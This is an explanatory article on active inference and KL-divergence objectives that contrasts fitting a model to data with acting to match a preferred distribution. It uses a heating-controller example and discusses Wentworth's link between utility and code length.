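# Active inference and distribution-matching agents: acting to fit preferences versus fitting models to data

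## What are a fitted model and a preference-driven agent?

A fitted model is a mathematical description that people adjust until it resembles their data. A distribution-matching agent instead acts on the world until outcomes resemble a fixed distribution that represents its preferences. Active inference, a theory of brain and behaviour that grew out of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work, combines the two by treating perception and action as different ways of making a model and the world agree.

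A weather station has records for a hundred days, eighty of them warm and twenty cool. A forecaster starts with a model that gives warm and cool days equal chances, then raises the chance of a warm day to 80% to match the records. In a house, the living room has been warm for half the hours of the day. The owner wants it warm for 80% of them and cool for the rest, when everyone is asleep, so the heating controller runs the boiler longer until the room's temperatures follow that pattern. Both the forecaster and the controller turn a fifty-fifty split into an eighty-twenty split, but the controller does it by changing the room rather than a model.

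### Surprise, entropy and divergence

A probability distribution gives each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers sum to 1. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) defines the surprise (or surprisal) of an outcome as minus the natural logarithm of its probability. An outcome that is certain has surprise 0, and less probable outcomes have more. Under the forecaster's adjusted model, a warm day has surprise −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.223 and a cool day has surprise −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.609.

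Entropy is the average surprise of draws from a distribution when the same distribution supplies the scores. For the station's weather it is

0.8 × 0.223 + 0.2 × 1.609 = 0.500.

Entropy measures, in effect, how flat a distribution is. With K possible outcomes, it ranges from 0, when one outcome is certain, to ln K, when all are equally likely. For two outcomes, the maximum is ln 2 ≈ 0.693.

Cross-entropy keeps the draws and changes the scorer. The forecaster's first model gave every day a probability of 0.5 whatever the weather, so each of the station's days scored 0.693, and so did the average. No model of this sort could remove all of that, because someone who knows only that one day in five is cool will still meet surprises. The removable part is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler), which is the cross-entropy minus the entropy:

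KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)] = 0.693 − 0.500 = 0.193.

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. Draws from the fifty-fifty distribution have an average surprise of 0.916 when scored by the eighty-twenty one. Subtracting the fifty-fifty distribution's entropy of 0.693 gives a divergence of 0.223.

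### Fitting a model to data

Let P_data stand for the distribution of the recorded outcomes and Q_θ for the model, where θ is whatever the modeller may adjust. Here θ is a single number, the probability of a warm day. Maximum likelihood is the rule of choosing the θ that makes the recorded data most probable. If the model treats days as independent, the probability it gives to the station's records is θ^80 × (1 − θ)^20, and the logarithm of that is

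80 ln θ + 20 ln(1 − θ).

The log-likelihood is −69.3 at θ = 0.5 and peaks at −50.0 at θ = 0.8. The difference, 19.3, is a hundred times the divergence of 0.193, because the log-likelihood is the cross-entropy multiplied by the number of days, with the sign reversed. The choice of θ doesn't change the entropy of the past days, so minimising the cross-entropy also minimises KL(P_data || Q_θ). Kenny points out that minimising the cross-entropy loss engineers use to train machine-learning systems is equivalent to maximising the likelihood.

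The method relies entirely on its data, so it can overfit when data are scarce. If the records covered only five days, all warm, the method would set θ to 1, and the first cool day would then have infinite surprise.

### Hidden causes and free energy

Most models of interest also describe what produces the data. A generative model is a probability model of how observations arise, usually from hidden states that nobody observes directly. Suppose the temperature at the station depends on which air mass lies overhead. The model gives southern air a probability of 0.75 and northern air 0.25. A day is warm with probability 0.95 under southern air and 0.35 under northern air. Warm days still make up 80% of the total (0.7125 + 0.0875), but the forecaster can now also use the temperature to infer which air mass is probably overhead.

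Say that today is cool. Southern air and a cool day occur together with probability 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.0375, northern air and a cool day with probability 0.25 × 0.65 = 0.1625. The sum, 0.2, is the probability of a cool day from any cause. Dividing each figure by it gives the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities of the hidden states in the light of the observation: 0.19 for southern air and 0.81 for northern, where the prior, the distribution before the observation, had 0.75 and 0.25. With s for the hidden state and o for the observation, the rule is

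p(s | o) = p(s, o) / p(o).

The posterior is the solution to a divergence minimization problem, as Kenny shows. Of all the joint distributions over air and temperature that rule out a warm day, the one with the smallest divergence from the model combines the posterior over air with certainty that the day is cool. Its divergence from the model is −ln 0.2 = 1.609, which equals the surprise of the observation.

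With two air masses, anyone can compute p(o) by hand. With the possible states of a whole atmosphere, or of a body and its surroundings, the sum has far too many terms. Variational free energy gets round the difficulty. Choose any distribution q(s) that is easy to handle, and define

F = Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(s, o)]

= Σ q(s) [ln q(s) − ln p(s | o)] − ln p(o)

= KL(q(s) || p(s | o)) − ln p(o) ≥ −ln p(o).

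The second line splits p(s, o) into p(s | o) × p(o), and the inequality holds because a divergence is never negative. So F is an upper bound on the surprise of the observation. The first line can be computed from the joint probabilities that the model supplies directly, without the long sum. Lowering F by changing q pulls q towards the posterior. On the cool day, a q that repeats the prior gives F = 2.35, and an even split between the two air masses gives 1.86. The exact posterior gives the minimum, 1.61, which equals the surprise.

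In machine learning, the negative of F is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. A common way to reduce F in a large model is the mean field approximation, which treats groups of hidden variables as independent of each other and updates one group at a time. No update can raise F, but the procedure may settle in a local minimum and miss a lower one.

The name "free energy" comes from physics. Geoffrey Hinton and his collaborators noticed that approximate Bayesian inference optimises a quantity of the same form as Helmholtz's free energy, which is the energy in a system available to do work, such as moving a piston. Kenny complains that Friston's early papers often conflated the two quantities and confused many readers, and holds that one can understand active inference without interpreting free energy physically.

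### Outcomes, policies and preferences

For the heating controller, an outcome, x, is whatever the preferences are about. If an outcome is the state of the room in a single hour, the controller could satisfy the owner's eighty-twenty pattern by heating the room continuously for 292 days and then switching off for the remaining 73. An owner who wants warm days and cool nights needs each outcome to be a whole day of readings, but single-hour outcomes are enough for the arithmetic.

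A policy, π, chooses actions based on the state reached, as a thermostat does when it turns on the boiler below 19 degrees. A plan fixes the sequence of actions in advance, as a timer does. Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is, and the expected utility of a policy is the average utility over the outcomes it may produce. The probabilities of those outcomes form the outcome distribution, P_π. In the thermostat example, this distribution depends on the policy but also on the boiler, the insulation and the weather, so the controller only partly controls it. The preferred distribution, P*, represents the agent's preferences. It is also called the goal prior, desire distribution or target distribution.

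| Symbol | Distribution | In the example | What can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P_data | recorded outcomes | 80 warm days in 100 | nothing; the days are past |
| Q_θ | fitted model | 50% warm at first, then 80% | the forecaster's choice of θ |
| P_π | outcome distribution | room warm for 50% of hours at first, then 80% | the controller's policy, within physical limits |
| P* | preferred distribution | room warm for 80% of hours | the owner; the controller holds it fixed |

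The forecaster minimises KL(P_data || Q_θ). A natural counterpart is for the controller to minimise KL(P_π || P*). Because the adjustable distribution comes second in the forecaster's formula and first in the controller's, the controller starts with a divergence of 0.223, compared with 0.193 for the forecaster.

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, go further and treat perception and action as a single problem. The agent's objective is to bring the actual distribution of everything in the system, including its sensory inputs and internal representations, as close as possible to one target distribution. If the inputs come from a fixed set of data, the agent can change only its representations, and the problem reduces to variational inference, as in the cool-day example. If the agent can influence its inputs, it also changes them through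 its actions, and the target then describes its preferences. The paper argues for this unification algebraically and contains no experiments, so it leaves open whether agents built on the formula would perform better than others.

### Direction of fit

Philosophers draw the same contrast without probabilities, and call it direction of fit. A belief should match the world, and is mistaken if it does not. A desire is satisfied when the world matches it, but is not mistaken just because the world does not. *The Irrelevance of Direction of Fit* (Law, 2007) quotes Mark Platts's well-known 1979 formulation that beliefs aim at the true and desires at realisation.

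The standard illustration comes from the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If all goes well, the two lists end up the same. If butter is on the shopping list and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record, and the detective should correct the word. Anscombe was writing about two ways of knowing what happens, and the passage doesn't mention beliefs or desires. The reading in terms of beliefs and desires began with John Searle in 1975, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*. Here, Q_θ corresponds closely to the detective's record and P* to the shopping list.

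The nature of the difference is less settled than the example suggests. Michael Smith, who defends the view, derived from Hume, that belief alone never moves anyone to act, proposed distinguishing beliefs from desires by how they behave. A belief tends to disappear when its holder perceives that things are otherwise, while a desire tends to persist and to dispose its holder to change things. Law gives counterexamples to both parts of this test. A teacher who has measured the two lines of the Müller-Lyer illusion still believes they are equal although they look unequal. Some desires also fade when they seem hopeless. Amartya Sen reported that Indian women typically rated their own health above the men's although they were no healthier, and suggested that they had adapted to having less access to care. A heating controller that adapted in this way would reset P* to match conditions in the cold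 room, reaching zero divergence without burning any fuel.

Law instead locates the difference in norms. Beliefs are judged by evidence, and desires by prudence and morality. On this account, a single state could be judged by both sets of norms. Law imagines someone who will receive a vast sum for believing that pixies are marching along the wall, and who therefore has a reason to keep the belief despite the evidence against it. Smith calls the idea of one state with both directions of fit incoherent. The dispute matters for any theory that uses one probability model to represent both what an agent expects and what it wants.

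Several fields now express both directions of fit in terms of probability. In machine learning, as Hafner and colleagues recount, researchers proposed divergence minimisation separately for perception, as variational inference, and for action, as KL control, in which an agent is penalised for pushing a system away from its uncontrolled behaviour. The related method of planning by inference computes actions as though success had already been observed. In neuroscience, Friston's active inference starts from the body's need to keep its internal conditions steady. On Kenny's account, an organism predicts the sensations that go with that steady state and acts to fulfil the predictions. It usually chooses among plans by their expected free energy, a score that combines preferences with the information a plan should bring. Agent foundations, the part of AI alignment research that studies what agents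 are in mathematical terms, came to the subject through data compression. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, johnswentworth (2021) equates optimising a system with reducing the number of bits that a particular code needs to describe its state. *Active Inference* (2026) argues that the neuroscientists' theory preserves the philosophers' distinction by keeping beliefs and desires in separate roles, even though the theory represents preferences as the logarithms of prior probabilities.

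## What changes when the world is adjusted instead of the model?

On paper, the forecaster's problem and the heating controller's look almost alike:

fitting: choose θ to minimise KL(P_data || Q_θ) = Σ P_data(x) ln [P_data(x) / Q_θ(x)]

acting: choose π to minimise KL(P_π || P*) = Σ P_π(x) ln [P_π(x) / P*(x)]

The first distribution sets the weights of the average. The forecaster's weights come from past days and stay the same while θ changes. The controller's weights come from its own behaviour, so a new policy changes both the terms in the average and their weights.

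### The entropy term

The forecaster can minimise the cross-entropy instead of the divergence because the entropy of past days is fixed. The entropy of P_π varies with the policy, so a controller that ignores it will behave differently from one that minimises the divergence.

Suppose the owner now wants the room warm for 90% of hours and cool for 10%, so that P* = (0.9, 0.1), and the heating can keep the room warm for any fraction a of the hours. The cross-entropy is

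−a ln 0.9 − (1 − a) ln 0.1 = 2.303 − 2.197a.

This is a straight line, so its lowest point is at the end of the range, a = 1, where it equals 0.105 nats (the unit of surprise when the logarithms are natural). At a = 0.9 it is 0.325. A controller that minimises cross-entropy therefore never lets the room cool, although the owner wanted it cool for one hour in ten. The divergence,

a ln (a / 0.9) + (1 − a) ln [(1 − a) / 0.1],

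is zero at a = 0.9 and 0.105 at a = 1. A forecaster whose records are 90% warm runs no such risk. The forecaster's cross-entropy, −0.9 ln θ − 0.1 ln(1 − θ), is lowest at θ = 0.9, exactly where the divergence is lowest, and grows without limit as θ approaches 1.

In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) call the two ways of acting evidence and divergence objectives. An agent with an evidence objective maximises the expected logarithm of P* under its outcome distribution P_π, or equivalently minimises the cross-entropy. An agent with a divergence objective minimises KL(P_π || P*). Because the cross-entropy is this divergence plus the entropy of P_π, the evidence objective favours a narrow future over a broad one that matches P* equally well. In a numerical demonstration, they used a two-peaked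 P*, the sum of bell curves centred on 1 and 4. The outcome distribution could be any pair of bell curves, so an exact match was possible. The evidence objective still produced one extremely sharp spike at the mode of P*, while the divergence objective reproduced both peaks almost perfectly.

The difference is starker when two outcomes are equally preferred. If P* = (0.5, 0.5), the cross-entropy is 0.693 for every value of a, so the evidence objective gives no reason to keep both outcomes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that methods built on expected reward collapse onto one of several equally good outcomes. Engineers often add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, but according to the paper this only opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning.

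The two objectives agree when every available policy has the same outcome entropy. Hafner and colleagues mention two such cases, inputs with no randomness and inputs whose noise has the same spread whatever the agent does. If a controller had to pick one state for the whole winter and nothing random interfered, its outcome entropy would be zero whichever state it picked, and both objectives would favour keeping the room warm.

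Millidge and colleagues also use the divergence objective to explain probability matching in human choices. When one option wins 90% of the time and another wins 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option on about a tenth of trials. They then win 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), although they could win 90% by always choosing the better option. Psychologists have often treated this behavior as irrational. On the divergence account, people are matching a distribution, and the extra exploration may help them in environments that change.

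The explanation works if the preferred distribution is over which option to choose. If it is instead over winning and losing, someone who wants to win at least 90% of the time minimises the divergence by always taking the better option. To produce the observed behaviour, people would have to prefer winning exactly 82% of the time, which is hard to believe.

### Covering the target or settling on a peak

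The order of the two distributions matters even when the entropy term is included. Suppose a room can be cool, lukewarm or warm, with target probabilities of 0.499, 0.002 and 0.499. The forecaster's target is the record of a building that is almost never lukewarm, while the controller's is the owner's preference for a room that is cool at night, warm by day and almost never in between. Both choose between the same two candidates, which are models for the forecaster and heating settings for the controller.

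| | A = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | B = (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster: KL(target \|\| candidate) | 0.39 | 1.61 |
| Controller: KL(candidate \|\| target) | 1.44 | 0.64 |

The forecaster chooses A and the controller chooses B. Warm hours make up half of the record, but B gives them a probability of only 1%. This adds 0.499 × ln(0.499 / 0.01) = 1.95 to the forecaster's score for B, and the other two outcomes subtract 0.34. In the controller's sum, A does badly because it leaves the room lukewarm for a third of the time, and the owner wants almost no lukewarm hours. This adds 1.71 to A's score. B leaves the room cool far too often, but this adds only 0.66 to its score.

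Machine-learning researchers call the forecaster's order mass-covering and the controller's order mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak of a distribution. *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) credits "mass-covering" to Tom Minka and "mode-seeking" to Christopher Bishop. In *Divergence measures and message passing* (2005), Minka wrote of "inclusive" and "exclusive" divergences.

Maximum likelihood tends to produce models that generalise too far, according to *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015). They can generate everything in the data, but also things that never occur there, as A does with its lukewarm hours. A model trained in the opposite order avoids unlikely behaviour so strongly that it may leave out whole parts of the data.

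For an agent, mass-covering can be the more harmful error. *Deconstructing Actor-Critic* (2026) examines reinforcement-learning methods that train a policy alongside an estimate of how good its actions are, and warns that a mass-covering policy may often choose actions away from the target's peaks. For example, if a robot can pass a pillar on the left or right, a policy that covers both options with a single bell curve will often steer into the pillar.

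The order of the arguments in the KL divergence only partly distinguishes fitting from acting. Variational inference involves no action, but it minimises KL(q || posterior), which puts the adjustable distribution first, as in the controller's problem. An approximate belief can therefore settle on one explanation of the data and neglect another.

The contrast also depends on no available candidate being equal to the target. If a third candidate were equal to it, both divergences would be zero for that candidate only. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows this by fitting two kinds of distribution. A bell curve, which has only a mean and a width to adjust, covers the target's mass in one order of the divergence and concentrates on one mode in the other, but a flexible distribution with a separate probability for every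 outcome can approximate the target well in either order.

The controller may have an alternative to A and B even without a new heating system. If it can use B half the time and B's mirror image, (0.01, 0.01, 0.98), the other half, the room's distribution becomes (0.495, 0.01, 0.495). The divergence to the target falls from 0.64 to 0.008, and the divergence from the target is 0.005. Mode-seeking is thus a weaker tendency than the collapse under the evidence objective, which happens even when an exact match is available.

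Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in any outcome's probability between two distributions to at most √(KL / 2), whichever order the KL divergence is taken in. An agent that brings KL(P_π || P*) close to zero must therefore produce every outcome about as often as P* prescribes. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on tuning diffusion models, uses the inequality to argue that the mass-covering order guarantees diversity, but wrongly holds that the opposite order can't. The two orders lead to different results only when the best available divergence is well above zero.

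### Where the samples come from

Most practical methods lower a divergence step by step, by following its gradient, the rate at which it changes as the adjustable numbers change. For the forecaster, only the cross-entropy depends on θ, so the gradient is

∇ KL(P_data || Q_θ) = −Σ P_data(x) ∇ ln Q_θ(x).

This is an average over the data, which the forecaster can estimate from the recorded days. As *An Introduction to Deep Generative Modeling* (2021) points out, minimising the divergence requires only samples, although computing its value would require the true distribution of the data. With θ at 0.5 and a record that is 90% warm, each warm day contributes −2 and each cool day +2. The average is −1.6, so raising θ lowers the divergence. The forecaster can reuse the same records at the new θ.

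The controller's gradient has an extra part because the policy also determines which outcomes occur. The product rule gives

∇ KL(P_π || P*) = Σ ∇P_π(x) ln [P_π(x) / P*(x)] + Σ P_π(x) ∇ ln P_π(x).

The second sum equals Σ ∇P_π(x), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Replacing ∇P_π(x) with P_π(x) ∇ ln P_π(x) in the first sum leaves

∇ KL(P_π || P*) = Σ P_π(x) ln [P_π(x) / P*(x)] ∇ ln P_π(x),

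an average over the agent's own outcomes. For P* = (0.9, 0.1) and a = 0.5, a warm hour contributes ln(0.5 / 0.9) × 2 = −1.18 and a cool hour contributes ln(0.5 / 0.1) × (−2) = −3.22. Their average is −2.20, so the controller should raise a. At a = 0.9 both logarithms are zero and the pressure stops. Under the evidence objective the gradient would be −2.20 at every a, which is why that controller goes all the way to 1.

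This is easy to get wrong in software. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, found that several open-source projects for training language models estimate the divergence from the model's own outputs and then differentiate the estimate. This treats the outputs as fixed data, although they depend on the model being adjusted, so the program computes only the second sum. At a = 0.5 that means +2 for each warm hour and −2 for each cool one, which cancel on average. In a small experiment the divergence grew under this method, probably because the updates amounted to random drift. A popular refinement of the estimate, differentiated in the same way, gives the gradient of the divergence in the opposite order.

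A real controller does not set a directly. It takes a series of actions a_t in states s_t, and the boiler and the weather do the rest. The probability of a whole history is a product of factors for the environment and factors for the policy. The environment's factors don't depend on the policy's adjustable numbers, so they drop out when one differentiates the logarithm. What remains is the average, over histories, of

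ln [P_π(x) / P*(x)] × Σ_t ∇ ln π(a_t | s_t).

*f-Policy Gradients* (Agarwal, Stone and colleagues, 2023) derives a gradient of this form for the distribution of states an agent visits. (The paper calls KL(agent || goal) the forward KL, but GX-Chen and colleagues, like most of the field, use that name for KL(goal || agent).) The controller can use the formula without knowing how the boiler works, but it needs to know P_π(x), how often each outcome occurs under its current policy. Agarwal and colleagues estimate this from each new batch of behaviour. Data from an old batch reflects an old policy, so they reweight it and limit how far the policy can move between batches.

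The gradient resembles the one in ordinary reinforcement learning, with −ln [P_π(x) / P*(x)] in place of the reward. An ordinary reward for a warm hour doesn't depend on how often the room is warm, but this term falls as warm hours become more common. It is ln(0.9 / 0.5) = 0.59 when the room is warm half of the time, and −0.09 when it is warm 98% of the time. The remedy in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* has a similar effect. It divides each reward by the outcome's current probability, so the policy ends up producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

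An agent could in principle minimise KL(P* || P_π) and so cover its target as the forecaster does. The gradient would then be an average over samples from P*, which someone would have to supply. GX-Chen and colleagues note that this amounts to maximum likelihood on those samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that drawing them is intractable for a language model that reasons in long chains of text, so its method uses an approximation within groups of outputs. The difficulty disappears when people can write examples of the behaviour they want. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) accordingly classes training on such examples with the forecaster's order of the KL arguments, and reinforcement learning with the controller's.

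### What each can reach

A model can only be as good as its family, the set of distributions that θ can produce. The forecaster's single number cannot express that warm days come in runs, but the forecaster can add a second number that does. The controller's outcomes depend on the insulation and the weather as well as its policy, so a better policy cannot remove the limits they impose.

A divergence KL(P || Q) is infinite if P gives some probability to an outcome that has zero probability under Q. In fitting, this happens when the records contain a kind of day that the model gave zero probability, and the forecaster can fix it by giving every possible kind of day at least a small probability. In acting, it happens when the agent has some chance of producing an outcome to which P* gives zero probability. Suppose the owner gives boiler breakdowns a preferred probability of zero, but the boiler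 has a 0.1% chance of breaking down under every policy. Every policy then has infinite divergence, so the divergence can't be used to rank them. If the preferred probability were one in a million instead, breakdowns would add only 0.001 × ln(1000) ≈ 0.007 to each policy's divergence, and the policies could be compared.

Agarwal and colleagues face this problem when the goal is a single state, because P* is then zero everywhere else. They replace the zeros with a small number ε. Away from the goal, the penalty ln [P_π(x) / ε] is largest for the states the agent visits most, which pushes the agent towards unfamiliar states until it finds the goal. Their family of methods, which covers KL and several other divergences, outperformed standard policy-gradient methods in a grid world, a maze and a simulated robot-reaching task.

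Leaving out an outcome is penalized much more heavily when fitting a model than when adjusting the world. A model that never predicts cool days has infinite divergence as soon as the records contain one, while a controller that never lets the room cool has a divergence of 0.105. *TMPO* describes a policy that collapses onto one peak as incurring no penalty, since outcomes with zero probability add nothing to the sum. But the outcomes the policy still produces do add to it. Always producing the same outcome x gives a divergence of −ln P*(x), or 0.693 if P* is split evenly between two outcomes. This divergence is finite and often small, so an agent may accept it to avoid an outcome that has almost no probability under P*.

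The same rule explains why forecasters don't use the controller's order on their records. If the hundred days include no hot ones, a model that gives hot days a probability of 1% has an infinite KL(Q_θ || P_data). *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2018) observes that this order would force the model to give zero density to every example it has not seen, which rules out generalising. In the usual order, reserving 1% for hot days adds only −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 to the divergence, but the penalty would be the same if that 1% went to days at minus 200 degrees. *Adaptive Density Estimation for Generative Models* (2019) says that maximum likelihood measures how much probability a model places outside the data but not where it goes, because training never draws samples from the model to check them.

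Physical limits can make the controller's two objectives lead to the same behavior. In a cold month, the boiler at full power might keep the room warm for at most 70% of hours. This is below the owner's preferred 90%, so both the cross-entropy and the divergence are lowest at a = 0.7. Once milder weather raises the maximum to 95%, a controller with an evidence objective keeps the room warm for 95% of hours, while one with a divergence objective stops at 90%.

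## Is every utility maximiser matching a distribution?

The owner of the heated house stated a preference as a pattern of warm and cool hours. Decision theorists usually start from a utility function, which gives each outcome a number but no target frequency. In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, John Wentworth shows how to turn any utility function over finitely many outcomes into a preferred distribution. An agent that maximises expected utility then also minimises the average length of a description of the world, in a code suited to that distribution. Wentworth also interprets the agent as making the world look like the distribution, but that interpretation needs an extra condition.

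### Utility as code length

A code gives each state of the world its own string of bits. The average string is shortest when common states get short strings, as in Morse code, where "e" takes one symbol and "q" takes four. The best code for a distribution P uses −log₂ P(x) bits for state x, which is the state's surprise measured in bits (one bit is 0.693 nats). If the code is the best one for P* but states occur with the frequencies in P_π, the average length is the cross-entropy of P_π scored by P*.

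Wentworth takes house-building as an example. Lumber can lie around a site in many arrangements, and a builder turns any of them into a house. A code for a world that probably contains a house gives short strings to states with a house and long strings to states with loose lumber, so building shortens the description. Suppose the site has eight possible states, a finished house or a heap of lumber in one of seven places. The builder's utility is 1 for the house and 0 for any heap. If P* gives the house a probability of 1/2 and each heap 1/14, the house takes 1 bit to describe and a heap takes 3.81, so building shortens the description by 2.81 bits.

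The general rule relies on the fact that an agent's decisions stay the same if one adds a constant to its utility function or multiplies the function by a positive number. One can therefore set

ln P*(x) = αu(x) + β, with α > 0,

and choose β so that the probabilities sum to 1. This gives

P*(x) = e^(αu(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ e^(αu(x)).

For the builder, α = ln 7 ≈ 1.95 produces the probabilities of 1/2 and 1/14. Averaging −ln P* over the outcomes of a policy gives the expected code length in nats:

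−Σ P_π(x) ln P*(x) = ln Z − α Σ P_π(x) u(x).

ln Z is the same for every policy, so the policy with the shortest expected code also has the highest expected utility. Conversely, any P* without zeros gives a utility function, u = ln P*.

The exponential rule predates the post and appears in *A conversion between utility and information* (2009). Wentworth guessed that Friston had "already said all this", and a commenter, mattmacdermott, confirmed that Friston often builds preferred distributions from utilities this way, for instance in a model of a rat in a T-shaped maze.

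### Does a shorter code mean a closer match?

To get from code length to matching, Wentworth splits the expected code length into two terms:

expected code length = H(P_π) + KL(P_π || P*),

where H is the entropy. The post prints the divergence with P* first. Leon Lang, who reviewed the post on the same site, suspected that this was the wrong order, and the heating controller's numbers confirm it. Its starting entropy of 0.693 nats and KL(P_π || P*) of 0.223 add up to the cross-entropy of 0.916, whereas the printed order would give 0.886.

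Wentworth reads the entropy term as a drive to make the world more predictable and the divergence term as a drive to make it look like P*. In the house example, only the entropy term changes. When the lumber is equally likely to lie in any of the seven places, the entropy is log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits and the divergence from P* is 1 bit. Once the house is certain to stand, the entropy is zero, but the divergence is still 1 bit because P* gives the house a probability of only 1/2. The builder has maximised expected utility without bringing the site any closer to P*. To match P*, the builder would have to leave the lumber unbuilt half of the time, which would raise the expected code length from 1 bit to 2.40 bits.

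An anonymous commenter made the point in general terms, arguing that if the agent can produce any distribution, it will put all the probability on the best outcome, so the two terms never balance and "it's all about the entropy term". Wentworth replied that the divergence still determines which outcome the agent picks. When the entropy is zero, the divergence is −ln P*(x), which is lowest at the most preferred outcome. That is correct, but an agent that always produces a distribution's most probable outcome isn't matching the distribution.

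### The coin and the die

If every policy had the same entropy, minimising code length and minimising divergence would be the same thing. Wentworth suggests thermodynamics as a setting where entropy cannot be reduced. But under the second law, entropy can still rise, and some policies raise it more than others. Another commenter, localdeity, observed that the energy in a charged battery has few possible states, while the waste heat left after using it has many. A policy that drains the battery therefore ends with more entropy than one that leaves it charged.

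Wentworth also offers a construction that holds the entropy fixed by enlarging the description of the world. Suppose an agent can set the number on a counter by flipping a coin, which gives 1 or 2, or by rolling a die, which gives any number from 1 to 6. The agent gets utility 1 if the counter shows 1 and 0 otherwise. P* gives the number 1 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other five numbers a probability of 1/10.

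| | Coin | Die |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Expected code length, in bits | 2.16 | 2.93 |
| Entropy of the counter | 1.00 | 2.58 |
| KL(P_π \|\| P*) for the counter alone | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| KL with both throws included | 2.16 | 2.93 |

A utility maximiser uses the coin, but an agent that minimises divergence uses the die, because the die's broad spread is closer to P*. Now suppose the agent always throws both and decides only which result to copy onto the counter, and the description of the world includes both results as well as the counter. The coin and die have twelve equally likely combinations, so the total entropy is log₂ 12 = 3.58 bits whatever the agent decides. The enlarged P* gives equal probability to the twelve combinations, which adds 3.58 bits to the expected code length. Subtracting the entropy removes the same 3.58 bits, so the new divergence equals the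 old expected code length, and both agents now copy the coin's result.

Edouard Harris wrote out a formal version in the comments, and Wentworth confirmed it. Harris adds a second variable that is independent of the outcome. The argument also needs the second variable's entropy to fall by as much as the outcome's rises, a condition Harris does not state. This condition holds if the second variable is always the throw that the agent did not use.

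The construction requires a list of random events whose total entropy the agent's choices cannot change. The list must include events the agent never triggers, such as the roll of a die it leaves unrolled, and any private randomness it uses to choose. The agent must also be unable to change the probabilities of these events. In the house example, the list could be a permanent record of where the lumber first lay. The entropy then stays at 2.81 bits, and building the house reduces the enlarged divergence from 3.81 bits to 1 bit.

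The enlarged divergence equals the old code length, so it reaches zero only if P* gives the best outcome a probability of 1 and the agent always produces that outcome. No finite α gives a probability of 1 when there is more than one possible outcome. The agent still minimises the divergence, but the resulting distribution may look nothing like P*. In the example, the counter shows 1 or 2 every time, although P* gives the other four numbers 40% of the probability.

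### The scale of utility

Wentworth leaves α free, and its value makes no difference to a utility maximiser. Suppose two outcomes have utilities u = (1, 0). The formula gives P* = (0.73, 0.27) at α = 1 and (0.99995, 0.00005) at α = 10. A maximiser that can secure the better outcome does so in both cases, but an agent that matches P* produces the worse outcome 27% of the time at α = 1 and about once in 22,000 times at α = 10.

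Substituting the formula for P* into the divergence gives

KL(P_π || P*) = ln Z − αE[u] − H(P_π),

where E[u] is the expected utility. Minimising this is equivalent to maximising E[u] + H(P_π)/α, so 1/α is the amount of expected utility that the agent will give up for one more nat of entropy. At α = 1, always producing the better outcome scores 1, while the 73–27 split scores 0.73 + 0.58 = 1.31. At α = 10, the same split scores only 0.79.

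Choices between gambles reveal a utility function only up to an added constant and a positive multiplier, so they cannot reveal α. Turning a maximiser into a matcher therefore requires information that the utility function does not contain. *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality* (2011) gives α a meaning by starting from an agent whose behaviour is a probability distribution. The paper assumes that only differences in utility matter, that gains in utility add up, and that the agent gives more probability to events with higher utility. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) illustrates the second assumption with a breakfast, where the utility of coffee and a croissant is, apart from a constant, the utility of the coffee plus the utility of the croissant given that one already has the coffee. The probabilities of the two steps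 multiply, and only a logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so the gain in utility from an event must be a constant times the log of its probability.

The 2011 paper also writes this constant as α, and describes it as a conversion factor between utility and information. Its α multiplies the logarithm, so it corresponds to 1/α in Wentworth's formula. For such an agent, one can observe the scale by comparing how often it chooses each option. But a strict maximiser gives every option except the best a probability of zero, however small the difference in utility. The theorem therefore describes agents that already spread their choices, and does not show why a maximiser should start doing so.

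The free scale also weakens an advantage Wentworth claims. In an exchange with localdeity, he argued that compression makes it meaningful to call a change large or small, which utility alone does not. But the saving in code length is α times the gain in expected utility, so doubling α would turn the builder's 2.81 bits into 5.61. Counting states avoids α but can give odd results. localdeity imagined a world with 2^100 states, of which an agent hates a quarter and likes the rest. Specifying one of the liked states still takes 99.58 bits, so perfect success shortens the description by 0.42 bits, however terrible the hated states are. Wentworth considered this desirable, because an agent that likes most states has an easy target. localdeity then gave the example of placing ten heavy rocks in a wall of a hundred cubbyholes. Filling the top row restricts the rocks' positions exactly as much as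 filling the bottom row, but takes more work. Wentworth replied that the bits reflect the work only if the description includes the other uses of the energy.

### Utility without an upper limit

Code lengths cannot fall below zero, so any code has a shortest string and therefore a best state. But a utility function may have no upper limit, as with an agent that always wants one more paperclip. Daniel Kokotajlo asked about this difference in the comments on Wentworth's post. Rohin Shah replied that a world with room for more paperclips also takes more bits to describe before the agent starts. If the agent could make only ten, its work might shorten the description from 100 bits to 1. If it could make 10^100, the description might start at 10^101 bits.

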